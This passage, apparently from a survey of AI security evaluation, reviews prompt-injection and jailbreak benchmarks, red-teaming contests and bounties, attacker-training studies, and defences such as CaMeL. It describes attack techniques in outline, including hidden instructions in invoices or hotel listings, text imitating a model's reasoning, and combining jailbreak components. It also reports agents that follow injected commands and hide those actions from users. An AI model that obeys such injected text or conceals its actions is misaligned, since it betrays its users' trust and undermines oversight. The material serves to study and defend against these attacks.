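| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is the most robust of these models. Its 34% is based on only 100 scenarios, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 44%, but even 44% is far below the others.

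Measured resistance depended heavily on the attacking model. When older Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. A tester with only those attackers would have reported perfect resistance. This is a problem for any benchmark meant to last, because a model that resists today's attackers may not resist next year's. Hiding the target's written reasoning from the attacker also helped somewhat, reducing the ASR on Gemini 4 Argon from 8% to 0% when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker.

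The test may exaggerate the danger, since an unwanted blood pressure reading hurts nobody. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs, but together they amount to ransomware. This is a fair reason to care about harmless calls, but their test covers only one call per scenario and doesn't show that an attacker could obtain the whole sequence. The results are best read as a measure of how well models rank instructions, and are a poor estimate of how often real attacks would cause damage.

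### Results for current models

Much of the public data comes from Gray Swan's contests, in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one with 13 models, 41 scenarios and about 272,000 attempts. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that an attempt counted only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and hid it from the user. AgentDojo doesn't require concealment, so the same agent would probably have a higher attack success rate there.

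Testers can then reuse the successful attacks on newer models. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, report that these reused attacks succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is a static test, because people wrote the attacks against other targets. The 34% for Gemini 4 Argon under adaptive attack suggests that the 1% understates the risk from a determined attacker, although the two tests also have different goals.

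Gray Swan also maintains an Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark, now at version 2.0, and draws attacks from its contests. It added results for the model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 2 December 2026. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark better than models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, for which The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92%.

Gray Swan also runs a trained attacker called Shade for model developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains the procedure. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents doing real coding and personal tasks, and chose a point in each where a stranger could have inserted text of any length. It replays the recording up to that point, adds an injection written by Shade and checks whether the target model does what the attacker wants in its next turn. This is more realistic than an invented scenario,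 but the target has to continue work that another model began, which can make it behave oddly. Shade was also trained against Claude models, so other models may look more robust than they are. The Beam report advises caution in comparing them.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests and conditions.

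Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so they measure the model alone. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, which shows that resisting injections and refusing malicious requests are separate skills. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark.

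In results OpenAI announced in October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Its failure rate on indirect injections was 2.87%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.77% in the summer, which is an improvement if OpenAI used the same test both times. Neither rate can be compared with Google's 13% or 34% without knowing how many attempts each case allowed and which safeguards were on.

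Such reports have often omitted the number of attempts. Early in 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results separately for four kinds of agent under attack, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not break results down this way or show how attack success rates changed with repeated attempts. Both matter to buyers, because repeated attempts can raise the rate several times over, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, and a buyer who wants an agent only to write code needs different figures from one who wants it to operate a graphical interface.

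Security companies report much higher failure rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight models as office agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every leading model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks the outcomes with programs. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Both companies stand to gain from alarming results, but their findings are compatible with the rates below 1%, because a model can resist old attacks in short tasks and still follow new ones hidden in long tasks.

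### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Developers also use injection tests to produce training data. They run an automated attacker against an agent, save all the attacks that work and train the agent to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found that collecting a larger number of successful attacks may not produce a better defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, covered the study for the news site Help Net Security.

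Two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice cases from AgentDyn. PISmith, which had beaten Meta-SecAlign in earlier tests, succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer did so on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attack methods not used in training either copy. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful attack method succeeded in.

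| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differ by only one or two cases. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the first row, where the gap is 20 percentage points. The margin of error on that gap is about 21 points if we treat the two results as independent samples, though comparing the copies case by case might narrow it. The 40 cases were also unusually hard because, as Zorz notes, the team picked ones in which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen model.

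A difference in usefulness also complicates the first row. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks completed 60.82% of ordinary tasks, while the other completed 54.64%. An agent that completes fewer of its own tasks may also complete fewer of the attacker's, so lost ability could explain part of the gap in that row. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

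The team attributes this to both attackers reusing tricks that had worked, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that the attacker could satisfy its variety feature by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a short list of basic techniques, then had another model rate how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, the average rating should rise as it produces more successful injections. RL-Hammer's average levelled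 off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after about the first fifth of the run. These results are a rough guide because the ratings come from language models and use only one outside collection.

The team's own system, PIPETTE, adds a reward for new techniques:

extra reward = success × (1 − how well known techniques explain the attack)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so the attacker gains nothing from a novel attack that fails. A successful attack earns no extra reward if the current list fully explains it. PIPETTE's ratings rose to about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

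PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains. The usual reward is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and ignores the injection, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the task gets the same 0 as one that obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two failures. PIPETTE still rewards the overall outcome but adds feedback on individual tokens. After this training, attackers with around 250 attempts per case succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases on the three models tested this way, and the hardened Qwen model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%).

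Those results are encouraging, but the attacking model in the original comparison, Qwen3.5-4B, was also small. If PIPETTE's final tests used a similar one, Kurakin and colleagues' experience with weak attackers suggests that a stronger model might break many more cases. The "thousands of successful attacks" in a developer's report may use only a handful of techniques. A count of distinct techniques would be more informative, even if people disagree about which attacks count as the same technique.

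### Systems in which injected text can't trigger actions

Training can make a model better at ranking instructions, but a test can sample only some of the injections an attacker might write. Another approach is to design the system so that obeying an injection has no effect. AgentDojo includes a simple version called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools it needs for the user's request, and the software blocks the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails gets a tool for reading them but not one for sending, so it can't forward an email even if the email tells it to.

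This defence cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, so the filter can't prevent it. If the model always picked only the tools it needed, no attack could succeed in the other 83%, however it was worded. The 7.5% was measured with fixed attacks, and a better attacker might raise it towards 17%.

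CaMeL, a later design also led by Debenedetti, protects more of these cases. One model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads the untrusted data and extracts the values the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before each tool call. FIDES, another design, also labels data and uses the labels to limit what the agent may do with it.

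For the plumber's invoice, the program would have three steps: open the file, extract the amount and account number, and make one payment. An instruction to make a second payment does nothing, because the program has no step for it. If *u* is the user's request and *d* and *d′* are any two versions of the outside data, the planned actions satisfy

*plan*(*u*, *d*) = *plan*(*u*, *d′*)

This holds for every possible injection, including those nobody has invented yet, because the planning model never reads the data. An ASR can't provide a similar guarantee. The guarantee depends on the software being free of bugs and the user's request being trustworthy. Testing is therefore still needed, but testers can examine a limited piece of ordinary code instead of searching through every possible text.

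Even when the steps are fixed, the attacker could alter the invoice so that the second model extracts the wrong account number. The software records that the number came from an untrusted file, so a rule can stop the payment until the user approves it. But an honest plumber's account number would come from the same file, so the user would have to approve that payment too. Stricter rules produce more approval requests, and a user who gets too many may start approving them without looking.

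Some tasks, such as dealing with whatever is in the inbox, don't suit a fixed plan. AgentDyn's helpful instructions cause the same difficulty, since the agent has to let outside text influence what it does next. The designer can forbid such tasks or relax the guarantee for them. Either way, benign utility should be lower if the test includes enough of these tasks. A benchmark in which every plan is obvious from the request would show almost no loss from a rigid design.

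The simple tool filter is also vulnerable in long conversations. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection could tell the agent to wait until the user assigns a task that unlocks the tool the attack needs. AgentDojo's first version didn't test this, because each run had only one user task.

Even a perfectly enforced plan doesn't protect the content of an answer. Suppose a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one hotel's listing contains a hidden instruction to recommend it above all others. The agent can follow its plan exactly, call only the permitted tools and still recommend that hotel because of the hidden instruction. No record in the simulated travel agency has changed, so a program that checks only for forbidden actions would miss the attack. A tester would have to compare the recommendation with the one the agent gives without the hidden text, and allow for the agent's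 answers varying between runs.

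## What do human red teamers add?

A program can only check for failures that somebody thought of beforehand, so a check for forbidden payments would miss a biased hotel recommendation. Human red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system fail, may notice such a failure without anyone telling them to look for it. Developers also use them to estimate how often attacks succeed.

Finding new kinds of failure and measuring how often attacks succeed require different designs. One example is enough to show that a new kind of failure exists, as long as other people can reproduce it. It doesn't matter how many attempts failed first, so the organiser can recruit varied people and let them try what they like. To measure a success rate, the organiser needs fixed goals, a fixed budget and attackers who resemble those in the threat model. Many published exercises combine elements of both designs,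 and a percentage from an exercise designed for discovery is hard to interpret.

### An early crowd

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic, in which 324 hired crowdworkers in the United States tried to get a chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so the exercise also produced training data. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with different safety measures. Many asked for insults or advice on violence, but some tried subtler attacks, such as coaxing the model into spreading misinformation.

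The crowd also showed that a defense that works on fixed prompts may not work against people who can adapt. Anthropic had found that showing a model 14 sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant made it less toxic on such prompts, but the samples made no clear difference against the crowd. Training on human feedback did help, and it helped larger models more.

The coverage was patchy even with almost 39,000 attacks. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a request for an insult and changing the group and first letter each time. Nobody tried to get harmful code, although the models had learned some Python. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found role-play attacks that were missing from the crowd's data.

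The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but other people often disagreed. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks for success, agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### People against automated attacks

People could break defences that automated attacks could not. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to get four defended versions of a small Llama model to comply with 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people worked separately on each request, each for at most 30 minutes. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes.

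On the three defences with open weights, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, people succeeded 70.4% of the time, whereas its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. The developers used a different set-up, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But anyone choosing between CYGNET and one of the open defences by automated score would have picked CYGNET, which people broke more often.

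The comparison favoured people because they could hold a conversation, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one turn, so part of the gap may come from the longer conversations rather than human ingenuity. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet available. They note that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more, and they don't claim that it is superior.

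By 2026 the evidence on whether people attack models better than automated systems do was mixed. People outperformed the search program in Nasr and colleagues' contest but did much worse than OpenAI's GPT-Red. Human and automated red teaming also overlap, since some human red teamers now use language models to help write their attacks.

### The bounty on Constitutional Classifiers

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the faults they find. Anthropic used one to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains these filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

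For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered red teamers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by an early version of the paper's filters. A single technique had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Scored against a list of relevant details, each answer had to do at least half as well as those of a model without safeguards. The team chose this goal because a novice would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon.

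Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to red team, and about 183 actively participated over two months. The team estimates from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours red teaming, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary uses the low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours". None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

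This was a strong result, but the system could not have been sold because the early filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Many of the best reports also exploited the grading more than the filters. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that earned points for their length.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after a filter had flagged the answer. The team didn't count it, which is fair in a test of the filters. But an attacker could still have used the error, and a test of the filters alone would have missed it.

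Anthropic then ran a separate public demonstration for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. In the last two, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week.

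The public demonstration and the invitation-only bounty are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions a bounty programme in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That matches the public demonstration, since participants in the invitation-only bounty found none.

Later rounds used eight questions and newer filters. Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for a round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*) and now runs a continuing bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems by the number of high-risk findings, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions.

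| Filters and the model they guarded | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both sides, Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one, Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| The same idea, using the model's internal signals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

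The newest system also refused only 0.05% of production traffic, so its robustness doesn't come from blocking everything. But its place at the bottom of the table is based on a single finding. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average. They would produce one or none about 12% of the time, even if the attempts were independent. The team had also changed the questions and payments by the third round.

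A more serious problem with the zero for the third system is that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort, as Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a specialist team at the UK AI Security Institute has found jailbreaks in every frontier system it has tested. When nobody wins a bounty, that is therefore good evidence that an attack is hard for those who entered, but weak evidence that no attack exists.

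### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan runs contests that anyone can enter, on a platform called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes its largest contest of 2025, which ran from 8 March to 6 April. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest, which offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked 22 models, whose names they didn't know, in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, an agent selling insulin was not allowed to charge more than $35 a vial, and the attacker tried to make it charge $350. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and participants could appeal to experts from the British and American AI safety institutes.

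*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but the paper reports a success rate of 12.7% because it counts user sessions. Sessions with indirect injections succeeded far more often (27.1%) than those in which the attacker simply talked to the agent (5.7%). Every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour that the contest targeted, so a reader could fairly give the success rate as 3.4%, 12.7% or 100%, depending on whether they count attempts, sessions or types of behaviour.

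Human red teamers commonly inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning. OpenAI later described GPT-Red, a trained attacker, as having discovered this type of attack, so people had already found at least one of GPT-Red's best attacks.

Gray Swan's contests are easy to mix up because several of them were large and the company publishes totals in different places.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Models | Successful attempts |
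|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Arena contest, September–October 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | 25 | – |
| Agent contest, March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 22 | about 3.4% |
| Indirect prompt injection, results published March 2026 | 464 | 272,000 | 13 | 0.5–8.5%, by model |
| Hazard Hunt, 16–27 November 2026 | probably 4,508 | probably 5.7 million | 24 | 0.3–11.4%, by model |

The figures for the 2024 contest come from Gray Swan, which confirmed the 2025 totals in a results post in May 2025. NIST describes the same injection contest as Gray Swan's *Latest News* but gives rounder numbers of more than 250,000 attempts by more than 400 people.

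In the Hazard Hunt, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest. Beside this contest, Gray Swan lists totals of 4,508 people and 5.7 million attempts without saying which contest they belong to. They are probably the Hazard Hunt's, although Gray Swan lists 26 models with them instead of 24, because they can't cover the whole Arena, which has tested 147 models in 19 contests. The success rate of 26% per person depends on the same totals. If they are the Hazard Hunt's and participants spread their attempts evenly across the models, even GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% success rate would mean about 650 successful attacks.

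Success rates from different contests can't show whether models are improving, because the tasks and rules change. In another contest, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked on all of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. More of them might have counted under the 2025 rules.

### What a contest can measure

A red-teaming contest can show that a failure is possible. It is also reasonable evidence about which of two models is harder to break, if the same people attacked both under the same conditions. The percentage of attacks that succeed is harder to use, partly because the attackers are self-selected.

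Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that the best attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson thinks fewer people are able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has responded with beginners' challenges and bigger prizes, including $300,000 for a prompt injection contest in October. If success rates fall from one year to the next, the models may have become more robust, or the best attackers may have stopped entering.

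Prizes also affect the rates. The 2025 contest rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. Participants seeking the most successes have good reason to reuse a working attack on the easiest models, while those who want to be first may spend days on an unbroken model, adding thousands of failures to its record. In Anthropic's bounty, an answer qualified for payment once it reached half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to look for anything better.

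Millions of attempts can make a rate look more precise than it is. Suppose 100 people make 100 attempts each, and only one person succeeds, by finding a trick and using it 90 times. The success rate is 0.9%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points. But without that person, the rate would have been zero. The Hazard Hunt may have had a milder version of this problem. If the unlabelled totals are its own, the 1,179 people who succeeded averaged 133 successes each.

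Nobody can rerun a contest under the same conditions either, because the participants have learned from it and the developers have changed their models. Even within one contest, a model's results can depend on when it enters. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest after participants had practiced for weeks, which may have made it look less robust than it was.

Gray Swan partly solves this by saving the attacks. It selected 4,700 from the 2025 contest and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per behaviour succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour broke most models on nearly all behaviours, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Testers can repeat this test, but the saved attacks are static, so they may understate the risk from adaptive attackers. The attacks saved from the later injection contest have the same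 limitation.

### Is red teaming too vague to reassure anyone?

In 2023 a US presidential order on AI told federal agencies to write guidelines for red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that the term covers too many different activities to support a rule. They reviewed six exercises, including Ganguli's, and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on who should attack, with what resources, or what counts as success. The organisers of only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and none published the full cost.

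None of the six cases led a developer to withhold a model. That could be reasonable if the developers had fixed the problems, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether they had. They conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a display of security that protects nobody. They don't consider it useless, because in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions for organisers, such as which version of the model they are testing, what risk they would accept, and who has to fix the problems the red team finds.

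Defenders of red teaming mostly answer by describing what it can do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, acknowledges the scepticism and argues for imitating real attacks on whole products, which tests of a model alone can't do. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a speaker presenting Gray Swan's work argues that fixed benchmarks give false confidence because their attacks don't adapt. Both are good reasons to use red teams, but a regulator can't use either to decide how much red teaming is enough. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is closer to the critics. It argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and that red teaming is a small part of the tools that safety requires.

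Anthropic's bounty shows that a red-teaming exercise can be much more specific than those Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Anthropic stated the goal, the threshold for success, the hours, the payments and the refusal rate. Defining an exercise this clearly lets outsiders understand the result, but they still have to trust the company that reports it. In this case, Anthropic also wrote the questions, graded the answers and decided what to do about the results.

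### Rules for outside testers

People who test models without an invitation may break the developer's terms of use by asking for forbidden content, and legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete ways to report a jailbreak. For biological and chemical weapons, both companies require testers to join a bounty and sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Some secrecy is sensible, because criminals could use an attack before the developer blocks it, but a permanent ban on disclosure also keeps governments and other affected companies from learning about it. Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Anyone can report one in Claude Fable 5, tell other developers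 about it and publish it at an agreed time. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever reporting programmes they have. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would grade reports and pass them to every affected developer. Both work on testing models from outside, so they would benefit from this reform. Software security has had a similar body since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that body.

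## What does it cost to break a model?

People who attack a model for long enough usually find a way through, so it is often more useful to know how much effort they needed than whether they succeeded. Security experts have long rated a protection by its work factor, the effort it takes to defeat it. A cipher with a key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible keys. Someone who tries them one by one needs about 2ᵏ⁻¹ attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the work. The designer only needs to make breaking the cipher take more work than an attacker would find worthwhile.

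Language models have no equivalent of a cipher's key length from which testers could calculate the effort needed to break them. Testers can only run the attacks they know and measure the effort involved, and someone else may know an easier attack. Even so, measuring effort can reveal differences that an attack success rate (ASR) hides. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One writes it immediately, and the other writes it only on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both models have an ASR of 100%.

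### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues compare the effort of different attacks by counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer does to run a model. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Each step of GCG runs the target on 128 candidate strings and calculates a gradient. Each step of PAIR runs the target once and the model that rewrites the prompt once. An attack with ready-made templates only runs the target once per step. For every attack, the team also counts the operations used to judge the answer at each step.

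For a budget of *λ* steps, let *R*(*λ*) be the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then, and *C*(*λ*) the average computation per request if the attacker stops at the first success. Plotting *R* against *C* for growing budgets gives a risk-compute curve. The "compute to 50% risk" is the point where the curve first reaches one half:

*C*₅₀ = min { *C*(*λ*) : *R*(*λ*) ≥ 0.5 }

*C*₅₀ is infinite if the attack never reaches a 50% success rate within the budget. Because *C* is averaged over all requests, including those where the attack failed, the cost per successful jailbreak can be up to twice *C*₅₀.

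The team gave each attack up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests. The table compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version of it that had extra safety training. Computation is given in trillions of operations.

| Attack | ASR, original | ASR, safety-trained | *C*₅₀, original | *C*₅₀, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |
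| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The effect of the safety training depended on the attack. It made PAIR less successful and about 43% more expensive, but it nearly doubled GCG's success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings of tokens. Even under PAIR, the original model resisted better at the smallest budgets, and the safety-trained model did better only at larger ones. A developer who tested with PAIR alone would have reported a clear improvement and missed the greater vulnerability to GCG.

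Ten steps is also a very short run for GCG, which attackers often run for hundreds of steps. So "not reached" doesn't mean that GCG can't break the original model half the time.

A step of a given attack takes about the same amount of computation on two models of the same size, so measuring computation adds little to counting steps when comparing them. Measuring computation is more useful for comparing attacks. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, GCG succeeded on 73% of requests and templates on 94%. The difference in computation was much larger, with GCG needing almost 18 times as much as templates to reach a 50% success rate.

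Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study, *C*₅₀ rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. However, the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each run takes about 15 times as much compute. That would account for most of GCG's increase even if the larger model were barely harder to break. The effect is smaller for templates because much of their compute goes to running the judge, which is the same size for every target.

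The absolute figures should also be read with some caution. By the team's own formula and text lengths, judging one answer should take at least 29 trillion operations, but the table lists only 21.2 trillion for the whole template attack. Ten steps of GCG on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics chip, or one to three minutes per request. The other attacks took less than 20 seconds per request.

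### Money

Outsiders can't count the operations a commercial model performs if its size is secret. But an attacker pays the provider for each token, so a tester can measure the cost of an attack in dollars. The research nonprofit FAR.AI did this for its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) began with 67 jailbreak components, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They adapted them because providers tend to block exact copies of well-known attacks. The components fit together in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations that a program picked at random and 500 that an experienced red teamer put together.

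The requests cover five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for technical information with little legitimate use, and half state a harmful purpose openly. Three automated evaluators check whether an answer complies, whether it addresses the request, and whether it contains enough of the harmful details on a list. An attempt succeeds only if the answer passes all three checks.

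Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in stages. A combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. A combination that passed the final stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The early stages should eliminate few of these, since a combination that succeeds 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests.

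The table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. The last column is the team's spending on random search divided by the number of these jailbreaks it found that way.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
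| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to work on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They mostly succeeded more often in the same weak domains that the random ones had found, so random search was a good guide to where each model was vulnerable but greatly understated how vulnerable it was.

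FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, adds that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 limited to the cyber domain cost $24. It also says the $58 attack works in every domain, but the technical results contradict this. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### How the dollar estimate works

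Dividing spending by discoveries gives the average cost of a jailbreak to someone who wants hundreds of them. A real attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The survivors get a longer test of 103 requests, enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. The expected cost is approximately

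price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose an attempt costs two cents, one combination in ten passes the first test, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and tries about 50 combinations, which costs $17.50 before the correction.

The correction is meant to avoid counting one weakness many times. For any two combinations, the team calculates the overlap by dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in either, ignoring components that every combination has. If ten equally good jailbreaks have no overlap, the correction is 1 and the cost stays the same. If every pair has an overlap of 0.5, the ten count as 100/(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8, separate jailbreaks. The correction is then 10/1.8, or about 5.5, and the cost in the example rises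 to about $96.

An attacker who draws combinations at random from this pool needs as many draws on average to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten unrelated ones, although Timm and colleagues reason that one weakness is harder to stumble on than ten scattered ones. Similarity matters more after discovery, because a developer who fixes the shared weakness may block all ten jailbreaks at once. The corrected price therefore partly measures how easy the model would be to repair.

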